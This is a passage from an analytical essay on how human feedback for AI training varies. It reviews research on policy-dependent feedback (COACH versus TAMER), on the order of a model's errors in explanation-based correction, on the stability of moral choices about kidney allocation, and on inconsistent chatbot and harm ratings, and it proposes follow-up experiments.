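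Suppose an agent is equally likely to take each of the three actions, so V is 5 and the best action earns +5. With a learning rate of 0.05, which the researchers used in a simulation, a single +5 raises the probability of the best action from 33% to about 39%.

The trainer doesn't have to know V exactly. On average, an action becomes more likely if its feedback is higher than the average feedback for the agent's actions in that situation. Scores of 0, 5 and 10 therefore have the same average effect as scores of −5, 0 and +5. COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, as long as the average feedback equals Q minus some amount that is the same for every action. A trainer can become stricter over time without misleading the agent if the stricter standard applies equally to all actions.

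Loss aversion breaks this condition because it changes some scores more than others. If a trainer multiplies every negative score by 2.25, then −5, 0 and +5 become −11.25, 0 and +5. Their average falls from 0 to about −2.1, so the middle action is above average and becomes more likely, which would not happen with accurate feedback. The best action still gains more, so in this example the bias makes the middle action more likely only temporarily and does not change which action ends up most likely.

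COACH also has to determine which action the trainer is responding to. A robot may act every 33 milliseconds, while people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. The algorithm therefore applies each response to a slightly earlier action, and uses a fading record of recent actions to spread the feedback across them.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, agree that COACH should converge when feedback follows the advantage function. But they argue that it can settle on a poor policy if trainers report only the immediate reward, or just mark each action right or wrong, because it does not discount later rewards. In their example, an agent that gives distant rewards a lot of weight should go left for a total reward of about 14, while one that gives them little weight should go right for about 10. COACH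 counts later rewards in full in both cases. Their modified version, E-COACH, applies the discount, and they prove that it converges with all three kinds of feedback, which is useful because a developer rarely knows in advance which kind a trainer will give.

### How praise can make TAMER unlearn

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, is an older method from Bradley Knox and Peter Stone. It treats feedback as a measurement of how good an action is by a fixed standard. The algorithm learns to predict the feedback for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe the learning rule. For a single action, it amounts to:

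new prediction = old prediction + α × (feedback − old prediction)

This can cause trouble when praise tapers off. Suppose TAMER has learned, from feedback the trainer gave while the agent was behaving badly, to predict 10 for the best action and 5 for the middle one. The agent now takes the best action regularly, and the trainer gives it only +1 each time. With α at 0.2, the prediction falls from 10 to 8.2, then to about 6.8, 5.6 and 4.7. It is now below 5, so the agent switches to the middle action. Under COACH, each +1 would have made the best action more likely.

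The best action has the highest number in every row of the advantage table, so the agent would choose correctly if all of TAMER's predictions came from the same row. It goes wrong because it compares a recent score with an old one that the trainer gave by a lower standard. The mistake may not last, since the trainer will probably punish the middle action and TAMER will then lower its prediction for it. As Shah and colleagues note, Knox and Stone expected TAMER to cope with inconsistent feedback by continuing to update. So although TAMER interprets each score as if the trainer's standard were fixed, this doesn't mean its designers thought people were perfectly consistent.

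MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the problem on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. First they showed it the ball alone and gave it many quick rewards for staying still. Then they trained it to move forward for the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward, and it then moved forward. One reward was much less than TAMER had predicted from the earlier quick rewards, so its prediction for staying still dropped below its prediction for moving.

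They also tried to teach the robot five behaviours with each algorithm. COACH learned all five, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three simple behaviours, such as following the ball, but failed to learn the two that combined simpler skills. The comparison is weak because the trainer was a co-author of the paper and deliberately gave the kind of feedback COACH was built to use. Poole and Lee add that it is unclear how COACH would compare with later versions of TAMER.

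In a more controlled test, the researchers ran each algorithm 99 times in a simulation on a small grid, with computer-generated feedback. When the feedback marked correct actions by a fixed standard, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the feedback was the exact advantage of each action, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve within 100 episodes in 29% of runs. However, this version of TAMER added up the feedback for each action, so weak praise could not lower an action's score. These failures must therefore have a different cause from the robot's. The simulation also doesn't show which kind of feedback people give, because no people took part.

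### Bias or teaching

Policy-dependent feedback looks like a bias if the aim is to measure how good an action is. The dog's step was the same in all three groups, but its mean score ranged from −18.3 to 9.8. If a developer pooled the responses and trained a reward model without the dog's history, the model would learn a score of about −6, assuming groups of equal size. That score matches no group's mean, and it would change with the mix of good and bad dogs.

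The same feedback looks like good teaching if the aim is to improve the learner. Praise encourages a bad dog to keep moving in the right direction, while criticism for the same step discourages a better dog from settling for a detour. A fixed score for the step would not do both. The trainers in the experiment were told to train the dog and used a slider to give treats and shocks, so it would be odd to treat their responses as failed attempts at measurement.

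Other research supports the idea that people use feedback to communicate. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments with virtual animals that tested whether teachers expect a learner to collect as much reward as possible or to treat each reward or punishment as a comment on what it has just done. The results favoured the second explanation. Ho, Cushman and colleagues also conclude that feedback is communication in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. But a comment such as "that was wrong" can refer to a fixed standard as easily as to past behaviour, and TAMER also treats feedback as a comment. These studies count against treating feedback as a reward to maximise, but they do not show that trainers judge each action relative to the last one.

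The two readings are easier to reconcile if the developer knows the trainer's baseline, V. Adding V back to the advantage recovers the fixed value. In the three-action example, a score of +5 from a baseline of 0 and −5 from a baseline of 10 both mean the action is worth 5. This suggests that developers should record what a rater has already seen as well as the score. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the baseline, though, and the "alright" group's responses show that the agent's past behaviour is not always a good estimate.

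Which reading is right also depends on the rater's task. A rater who is supposed to score a leaflet's accuracy for patients is biased if they give it fewer points because the previous leaflet was excellent. But a user who is coaching a chatbot through a series of drafts may reasonably praise a mediocre draft for finally including a warning. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which researchers changed the meaning of trainers' silence by telling them that the agent would take it as approval or as disapproval. People also differ in their habits, with some mainly rewarding correct actions, others mainly punishing mistakes, and some doing very little of either.

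An algorithm could therefore go wrong by assuming that every trainer gives relative feedback, just as it could by assuming fixed standards. Zhang and colleagues suggest building systems that work with several kinds of feedback, or that infer which kind each trainer is giving. Asking raters whether they are judging quality or improvement would be simpler, although some would probably still mix the two.

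It is unclear whether anyone has replicated the dog experiment, and both Zhang and colleagues and Poole and Lee rely on the 2017 paper when they describe policy-dependent feedback. The experiment's results may not apply to people who use language models. A chatbot user can say that a draft is better than the last one but still too long, whereas the dog's trainers had to express both judgements with one slider position. The trainers also knew what perfect behaviour looked like, while someone revising a cover letter usually has no such clear target. Without one, users might judge a draft more by comparing it with the previous one, but the dog experiment did not test that.

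## Showing an AI's errors early or late

The virtual dog's trainers judged the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested whether a model's early mistakes similarly affect how people correct its later ones. In two experiments with 713 people in total, the order of the mistakes made little difference to the quality of the feedback.

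### Correcting a model's reasons

The experiments simulated explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations for its outputs. A model that diagnoses disease from X-rays can be right for a bad reason, such as a background feature of the scans that happens to correlate with the disease. Its accuracy score won't reveal this, but a map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis can. A user who sees the background highlighted can then mark it as irrelevant.

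The process is a loop:

1. An algorithm selects some items, usually those on which the model is least certain, and shows the user each output with its explanation.
2. The user confirms or corrects each explanation.
3. At the end of the session, the algorithm uses the corrections to update the model, and a new session begins.

Because the algorithm picks the items, mistakes can cluster by accident at the start or end of a session. Each update can also change the error rate from one session to the next. Pesenti and colleagues study these two cases separately because the remedies differ. Shuffling the items would deal with an order effect within a session, but if the effect carried over to the next session, developers might have to recruit new raters after every update.

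Psychologists distinguish between primacy effects, in which earlier information gets too much weight, and recency effects, in which later information does. Suppose a rater's impression of a model is a weighted average:

impression = w × early accuracy + (1 − w) × late accuracy

If a model is right 40% of the time in the first half of a session and 80% in the second, weighting the halves equally (w = 0.5) gives an impression of 60%. A primacy effect that raises the first half's weight to w = 0.6 lowers the impression to 56%, and a recency effect that reduces it to w = 0.4 raises the impression to 64%. If the model instead goes from 80% to 40%, with the same total number of mistakes, primacy gives 64% and recency gives 56%.

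### Kitchen rules and face boxes

Earlier studies disagreed about whether order matters. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found that it does. In the study, students checked whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple. The students could search 30 cooking videos with an AI system that recognised some ingredients well, such as carrots, but not others, such as pineapples. Of the 110 students in the analysis, about half began with four rules that showed the system's strengths, and the others began with four that showed its weaknesses.

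Students who saw the strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the system after its early success. Students who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the system recognised what it was good at. Explanations of the system's results made students more confident about predicting what it would recognise, but no more accurate. They were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations.

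The study measured the extra mistakes and inferred over-reliance from them. Students who saw the weaknesses first might have run more searches to check the system if they trusted it less, but the number of searches per rule did not differ detectably between the groups. The order of the rules also explained only about 6% of the variation in mistakes.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that whether an AI system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same had no significant effect on how much people trusted it at the end. The 153 participants checked boxes that the system had supposedly drawn around human faces, in three rounds of 30 images. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%, and everyone saw 18 errors in total. Participants noticed the changes and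 rated them accordingly.

Participants who had to correct the boxes trusted the system less than those who only marked each image right or wrong. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. The difference in trust is less certain than it first appeared. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, combined part of the old data with new groups and found no significant difference in trust. The difference in perceived accuracy just missed significance, although the paper's abstract still presents both differences as results.

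The studies may disagree about the effect of order because their methods differed. Nourani's students chose what to search for, could not correct the system and did everything in one session. Honeycutt's participants worked through several rounds, and the researchers measured only what they said about the system. Pesenti and colleagues point out that such self-reports often predict behaviour poorly. Neither Nourani's study nor Honeycutt's measured whether order affects users' corrections, which a developer would train on.

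### Six seconds to find a blurred face

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) adapted the face task to measure this. Each participant saw a series of heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face and a box marking where a model had supposedly found it. There was no model, and the researchers had placed the boxes themselves. Participants had six seconds per image to confirm the box or move it to a better position. The researchers told them to put accuracy before speed and offered a chance of a £10 bonus for correct answers. The full instructions are in the December 2025 version of the paper.

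Some boxes fitted the face exactly, some overlapped it by 25% and some missed it completely. The researchers used pilot studies to choose equal numbers of images in which the face was easy or difficult to find. They deliberately made some mistakes hard to spot, since an order effect might not show up if every mistake was obvious.

The experiments used two main measures:

- Feedback accuracy is the share of the face's true box that the participant's final box covers.
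- Agreement is the share of the model's box that the participant's final box covers.

Suppose the model's box overlaps the true one by 25%. A participant who confirms it scores 1 for agreement and 0.25 for accuracy. A participant who moves it exactly onto the face scores 0.25 for agreement and 1 for accuracy, so some agreement with a partly wrong box is correct.

### Errors within one session

In Experiment 1, 359 people each judged 40 images in one session. The model was correct on 60% of the images for everyone, but its errors came at different times for different people.

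| Model's accuracy, first half to second half | Feedback accuracy | Agreement with wrong boxes, easy images | Agreement with wrong boxes, difficult images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 80% | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 60% to 60% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 80% to 40% | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Order made almost no difference to the overall quality of the feedback, but people who saw most of the model's errors early agreed less with wrong boxes on difficult images. Pesenti and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early errors made people rely less on the model when they weren't sure where the face was. The participants did not seem aware of it. Their average ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness, on a seven-point scale, were 3.06, 3.11 and 3.13.

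The effect looks larger when compared with perfect feedback. Half of the wrong boxes overlapped the face by 25% and the other half missed it, so someone who always found the face would have an average agreement of 0.125. All three groups were close to that on easy images. On difficult ones, agreement was higher than that by about 0.065 for people who saw the errors early and 0.115 for the others, a reduction of more than 40%. But their feedback was not noticeably better overall, because rejecting a wrong box helps only if the person then finds the face.

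Whether primacy was the cause is less clear. Agreement with wrong boxes averaged 0.24 both for people whose model started at 80% and for those whose model stayed at 60%. If early success builds lasting trust, the first group should have agreed more.

The timing of the errors is another problem. Of the eight wrong boxes on difficult images, six came in the first half of the session in the group that saw accuracy rise, and six came in the second half in the group that saw it fall. The averages therefore compare mostly early judgements with mostly late ones, and practice or tiredness could have affected them. Any resulting difference is still an order effect, but it may not come from an early impression of the model. Comparing only the wrong boxes in the second half would test that better, but with two on difficult images in one group and six in the other, there would be little to compare.

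### Errors before an update

Experiment 2 avoided the timing problem by giving everyone the same final session. In a first session of 40 images, the model was correct on 40%, 60% or 80% of them, depending on the group. The 354 participants then waited five seconds while the researchers told them that the model was being updated with feedback from all users. In the second session, every group saw the same 40 images in the same order, and the model was correct on 60% of them.

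The first session had no significant effect on agreement in the second. Average agreement was 0.63 after a 40% session, 0.62 after a 60% session and 0.61 after an 80% session. By a rough calculation based on how much participants varied, the gap between the 40% and 80% groups is between zero and 0.04, so a large effect is unlikely. Feedback accuracy averaged 0.78 in every group, and ratings of the model did not differ significantly either.

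Accuracy differed slightly between the groups only on images with wrong boxes. People whose model had apparently improved from 40% to 60% scored 0.68, while those whose model had fallen from 80% to 60% scored 0.70. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the improvement may have made people rely on the model slightly more, but warn that the result could be noise. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of a primacy effect and would better fit a reference-point explanation, because a 60% model looks good to someone used to 40%.

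### Did the announcement reset expectations?

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants may have reset their expectations when they heard about the update. In the weighted-average formula, the announcement would then have reduced w, the weight of everything before it, to zero. They find this possibility reassuring because it would mean people can adapt to a changed model as long as they know it has changed.

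Experiment 2 cannot test this explanation because every participant heard the announcement. They also knew from the start that they would later judge a different version, because the instructions mentioned the update. They may have reset their expectations, or the first session might have had no lasting effect even without the announcement.

It is also unclear whether the groups had formed different expectations that could then be reset. Agreement with the model during the first session was 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 in the three groups, which Pesenti and colleagues take as evidence that varying the model's accuracy had worked. But someone who ignored the model and always found the face would also agree more often with a more accurate model. Participants' ratings of the model after the first session would be more informative, but the paper does not report them separately.

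The 2026 experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues provide a partial test. In a face task with 107 participants, they told some people that the system would update between rounds and others that their answers would go to researchers for quality control. Which explanation people received made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. But the system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout, so nobody had an unusually good or bad first session. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment and the researchers recruited the other two later, so this was not a single randomised comparison.

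Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first and third rounds, and the researchers found no sign that the announcement changed this decline. This is weak evidence against a reset, because if each update had erased earlier impressions, estimates among people who knew about the updates should have stayed roughly level. But the groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

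Researchers could directly test whether announcing an update resets raters' expectations by repeating Experiment 2, telling half the participants that the model had been updated and the other half that it was unchanged. If the announcement does reset expectations, telling raters about a new version would be a simple remedy, but raters would keep their old expectations if developers switched versions silently.

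### Why faces may be a favourable case

The results are good evidence that order does little harm in a short task with a correct answer. Each photograph, though blurred, contained a face in a definite place, so participants could look for it instead of relying on their opinion of the model. The clearest effect in Experiment 1 appeared where the face was hardest to find. Someone judging the tone of a condolence letter has no such fact to check, so earlier letters might have more influence, but neither experiment tested this.

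The sessions were also very short, since 40 images at six seconds each take four minutes. An annotator who works with a model for weeks has far more time to form a fixed opinion of it, but also more chances to correct that opinion.

The type of task may matter. In two further experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues asked 144 online workers and 94 students to review a system that sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. The system's accuracy again stayed at 80%, but this time participants thought it was improving. The researchers suggest that people may have gradually come to accept the system's reasoning because the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion.

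They acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. The text system also gave fuller explanations than the face system, and whether a passage was about history or computer science was still a matter of fact. These changes also do not show a path effect, because the analysis compared earlier rounds with later ones, not people who had seen different sequences. The changes do show that people's opinion of an unchanged system can drift in either direction, so applying results from faces to chatbot drafts is risky.

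### What an experiment on preferences would need

A study could keep the structure of Experiment 2. One group would start with 40 mostly poor cover letters and another with 40 mostly good ones, and both would then judge the same 40 letters in the same order. Researchers could not score accuracy, but with random assignment, a difference between the groups' judgments in the second session would still show a path effect.

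The researchers would need an independent way to decide which letters were poor. A separate panel could rate them first, as Pesenti and colleagues used pilot studies to sort the images. But people may disagree about which letters are poor, so each participant could rate some sample letters a few days before the first session, and the researchers could use those ratings to choose that person's letters.

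Researchers should tell half of each group that a new version of the system wrote the second set, and the other half that the version had not changed. This would require a much larger sample. Suppose that raters' average scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 15. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 390 people per group. To test whether the announcement removes a difference of that size, they need four groups of about 780, or more than 3,100 people, because they are comparing two differences, each with its own sampling error. The largest group in either of Pesenti and colleagues' experiments had 121 people.

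The hardest part would be separating bias from learning, since reading 40 good cover letters may give someone a legitimate reason to be stricter. To test this, researchers could show everyone the same wide range of letters after the second session, then ask them to judge some of the earlier ones again. If the groups then agreed, their original difference probably came from the range of letters each had seen. A lasting effect of the first session would be more likely if they still disagreed. Repeating some letters within a session would also show how much people's judgments vary by chance.

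The study should record which letters people choose or edit as well as what they say about the system, because the groups in Experiment 1 behaved differently but did not differ in their ratings of the model. It should also run over several days, as Honeycutt and colleagues recommend for future work on how opinions of a system change.

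## The same questions asked again: kidney allocation and chatbot ratings

Researchers can test whether a judgement with no correct answer is stable by asking for it again on another day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with 404 people who chose which hypothetical patient should receive a kidney. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time. This is good evidence that moral feedback is unstable, though it only weakly indicates why.

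### Choosing between two patients

Each session had 60 choices. In each one, participants saw two patients who needed a transplant and decided which should have priority for the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: dependent children, years of life gained from the transplant, years on the waiting list, hours of work possible afterwards, alcohol use before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

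Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had already run similar studies with 30 and 82 people. The new study started with 1,410. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The sessions were usually about two days apart. People who keep coming back may be more conscientious than raters in general, so the results could understate instability.

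Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. In the easiest pairs, nearly every feature favoured the same patient. For example, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but the other seven features all favoured B. In the hardest, the features were split roughly evenly between the two patients. The researchers shuffled the features and the patients' left and right positions each time so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

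### How often the answers changed

Keswani and colleagues measure response stability for each person and each repeated pair:

RS = times the person chose their dominant answer / times the person saw the pair

The dominant answer is the patient the person chose at least half the time. The paper's formula defines RS as the share of answers that match the dominant one, which fits the stated range of 0.5 to 1. The paper's wording instead describes RS as the share that deviate from it, which does not fit that range. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten has a stability (RS) of 0.8, or an instability of 20%.

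With an instability of 20%, two answers to the same question will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), not 20%, if each answer independently has a 20% chance of being the less common one.

A person who answered by tossing a coin would have an expected instability below 50%, because the formula treats whichever answer came up more often as dominant. The expected figure is about 34% over six showings, the number in three sessions, and about 38% over ten. An instability of 20% is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to coin-tossing. People who completed fewer sessions will also look slightly more stable than they are.

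Participants' answers were significantly less stable on pairs with more trade-offs. The researchers also measured how hard each choice was for each person. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature, then calculated a score for each patient, and treated a choice as harder when the two patients' scores were closer. Stability fell by about 4 percentage points for each point the gap narrowed. It was also lower for people whose choices seemed to depend on more features, and for those who took longer to answer.

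Keswani and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that instability is more than random noise, but the effect of difficulty does not show this, because purely random error should make close choices unstable even if nobody's values change. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, such error makes a person choose the less-favoured patient 27% of the time when the scores are one point apart, but only about 5% of the time when they are three points apart.

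Noise can also distort the measurements. Someone who answers erratically gets small estimated weights, which make every pair look close. Erratic answers also tend to spread weight across all eight features, so a careless participant can look like one who considers them all.

### Whether people changed their rules

The researchers also tested whether people's overall way of choosing had changed. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, had the models predict the same 10,000 random pairs, and compared the predictions from different sessions. They call the result model stability:

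MS = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

Agreement fell as the time between sessions increased. The correlation was weak (−0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1), but it is more informative than the effect of difficulty. If people had fixed preferences and made independent random errors, sessions a week apart would agree as well as sessions two days apart. The decline therefore suggests that something else changed between sessions. Time itself may not have been the cause, because people who went longer between two sessions had often made more choices in the meantime.

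Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both measures. Of these participants, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one. People with stable responses relied on fewer features over time and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them, while those with unstable responses continued to use many features.

The paper also reports that people who were unstable on both measures substantially changed the importance they gave each feature. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and a measure called model shift. But model shift is a running total of squared changes, so it can only go up. A better test would compare the changes between successive sessions with the changes that noise alone would produce.

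### Predicting unstable people

Instability made people's choices harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also trained GPT-2, an older language model, on everyone's answers together. It made more errors than the small neural network for every group, but the gap between the two groups was smaller, at 5 percentage points.

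Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone randomly departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. It is more useful to test whether predictions get worse over time, since random error would keep the error rate constant.

The models' predictions got worse over time for the least stable group. The researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, and errors increased significantly with the number of choices since training for three of the four training sessions. There was probably some real drift, but the paper's regression coefficients imply a rise of only a few percentage points, so most of the errors had other causes.

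### Why the cause is unclear

Shuffling the layout reveals instability that a fixed layout would hide. A participant who always clicked the left-hand patient would seem perfectly consistent if patient A were always on the left. With random positions, the same participant would choose A about half the time.

But shuffling also mixes several possible causes. A person might change their answer because of where the patients appeared, which feature came first, which patients they had just seen, tiredness, random error or further thought. Nobody assigned participants to contrasting sequences, so a changed answer does not show which of these caused it.

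The public data from Keswani and colleagues might allow a partial test. Their technical notes mention a session number and creation time for each response, and they generated the features of most unrepeated pairs at random. If they did so separately for each participant, participants saw different earlier pairs by chance. Researchers could then check whether people answered a repeated pair differently after seeing several patients with unusually large gains in life expectancy. But such differences would tend to average out over a session, so an experiment that deliberately created them would be a much stronger test.

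### The same test after different histories

To separate path effects from noise and reflection, researchers could give randomly assigned groups different histories and then ask them the same questions:

1. Everyone reads the same description of typical patients, including the full range of years they might gain, so that the groups start with the same facts.
2. Everyone answers the same 12 test pairs. In one, patient A would gain 12 years and patient B only 8, but B has two more children.
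3. One group makes 40 choices between patients who would gain about 5 years. The other makes 40 choices between patients who would gain about 20. All other features vary in the same way for both groups.
4. Everyone answers the test pairs twice more, in the same order and layout, with unrelated pairs in between.
5. A week later, everyone answers them again. The researchers then show participants any conflicting answers, without saying which came first, and ask which they stand by.

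Prospect theory predicts the direction of the path effect. If the first group's reference point is 5 years, patient A's 12 years and patient B's 8 count as gains of 7 and 3. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the difference in value between them is about 2.9. If the second group's reference point is 20 years, the same outcomes count as losses of 8 and 12, and the difference is about 6.0. A's four extra years therefore count roughly twice as much for the second group, which should choose A more often.

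| Cause | Repeats within a session | Difference between groups | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary | None on average | Answers still vary |
| Path effect | Answers may be steady | The 20-year group chooses A more often | The difference may fade |
| Reflection | Answers may be steady | None, if both groups reflect in the same way | People keep and defend their new answers |

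The two histories could also lead people to reflect on different things. For example, choosing between patients who would all gain only a few years might make someone think harder about the patients' children. The last step would help check for this. If most people in both groups stood by the same answer when they saw the conflict, the earlier difference was probably not a considered change of mind.

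Noise would make the path effect harder to detect. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other would choose A if they made no random errors. If each answer has a 20% chance of flipping, the observed shares become 56% and 44%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 270 people per group instead of about 95. Those figures assume one test pair per person, and using several should reduce them.

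### Which preference should an AI follow?

When a person's preference changes, should an AI system follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither? Keswani and colleagues argue that the answer depends on why the preference changed.

Some people came to rely on fewer features. If they were getting tired, the AI should follow their earlier, more careful answers, but if practice helped them work out what mattered, it should follow the later ones. The same sequence of choices is compatible with both explanations, so the choices alone may not be enough to decide which answers to follow.

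An AI can average out random variation in a person's answers and follow a considered change of mind. Path effects, where the answer depends on what the person experienced beforehand, are harder to handle because there is no obvious reason to favor one history over another. But an answer that the person would give after either history is a safer guide than one they would give after only one of them.

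Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. This would help, but people's explanations can also conflict with their choices. At the end of the fifth session, participants reported how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable responses tended to report using more features than their choices suggested, although the evidence for a difference between groups was borderline (p = 0.05). An AI that learned from their choices would therefore use fewer features than one that learned from their explanations.

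Keswani and colleagues contrast kidney allocation with recommending films or music, where following the wrong version of a preference does little harm. An allocation system that adopted every new preference immediately could treat two identical patients differently because they arrived on different days. This is a reason to wait to adopt a changed preference until it has lasted for several sessions and the person who expressed it has confirmed it.

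### Accidental repeats in chatbot ratings

The kidney researchers repeated questions by design. Ghafouri and colleagues instead searched existing chatbot feedback for cases where the same person had judged similar material more than once.

One of their sources was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants scored answers with a slider, and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the highest-scoring one continued the conversation, giving two answers in each later turn. A person's first scores therefore determined which model they judged afterwards.

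Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar prompts from the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They report that 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, were inconsistent. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs, 55% were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

Neither figure measures how often people changed their minds, because similar prompts can receive different answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had the same prompt and the same answer, and 44 of those also came from the same model. In almost all the other 71, people scored different answers differently, as they were supposed to.

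The 44 identical cases are better evidence of inconsistency. In one, a person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such scores as coming from different occasions, but that may not be true. In later turns, PRISM showed two answers from one model together, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. One published example refers to earlier advice about investing, which suggests it came from a later turn and that both copies probably appeared on the same screen.

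Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper also include a score of exactly 50. Some people may have left a slider in the middle when they saw a duplicate, but this is a guess. Checking the conversation and turn for each score would show how many of the 44 cases involved scores given at different times.

The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, in which the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences that the person constructed on the spot. They attributed four others to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. These classifications are interpretations of what people were thinking. For greetings, for instance, the researchers decided that nobody could plausibly have a strong preference, so they classified every inconsistency as a non-attitude.

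### When inconsistency might be good judgement

For their second source, PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so response stability was impossible to calculate. Ghafouri and colleagues used an inconsistency ratio instead:

ratio = variance of a person's scores within a harm theme / variance expected from a random set of that person's scores

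A ratio below 1 means a person's scores vary less within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, than they do overall. People with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are also more permissive. If so, pooling more raters will not remove the resulting bias.

But a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a rater is inconsistent. Suppose one rater gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30. Their scores don't vary within either theme, so their ratio is zero. Another rater scores each request by how dangerous it is, and gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within both themes. Their ratio is about 1, the same as for random scores, even if they would give the same scores tomorrow.

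This is a serious problem for PluriHarms because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so people should vary their scores within a theme. The ratio may partly measure whether people judge the topic or the particular request. The scale's upper limit could also contribute to the link with strictness, since someone who scores every child-safety prompt near 100 has little room to vary within that theme.

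### What happens when developers exclude inconsistent raters

To test how inconsistent raters affect labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly selected five raters for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that excluding raters with high inconsistency ratios reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

Their appendix makes this figure uncertain. Compared with using everyone, using only the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine changes from both groups.

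The choice of prompts probably also increased the number of reversals. Li and colleagues aimed to put 64% of prompts in the middle of their harm range, where opinion is often closely divided. If 45% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, but 55% of those left after exclusion do, the likely majority label changes. Excluding a random half of the raters would also reverse some labels, but the paper does not report how many.

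It is therefore unclear whether exclusion removed error or a legitimate point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio, so excluding people would not obviously target one social group, but it would still remove many of the more permissive raters. The paper leaves open whether exclusion would improve a reward model.

The kidney study suggests another risk in excluding people with unstable answers. Doing so would mostly keep those who relied on few features and came to depend more on one, and remove many who seemed to weigh several considerations. Little is lost if that apparent complexity is just noise, but if it is real, the AI would learn mainly from people who found the dilemmas easy.

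Response times give mixed evidence on whether unstable answers came from carelessness or real difficulty. People whose answers and models were both unstable answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, so some of them may have been careless. But across the repeated pairs, slower answers were slightly less stable, which fits difficulty better than haste.

Repeating both clear and difficult items would help developers decide which inconsistent raters to exclude. A rater who changes their answers only on close cases may have a real conflict of values, while one who also changes them when one output is plainly better is more likely to be careless or confused. Developers could exclude the second rater and keep the first rater's divided answers as evidence of a weak preference.

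### What datasets need to record

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on consistency. A rater can judge the same item again later, judge a reworded version of it, compare the same two outputs in reverse order, or judge different items that involve the same value.

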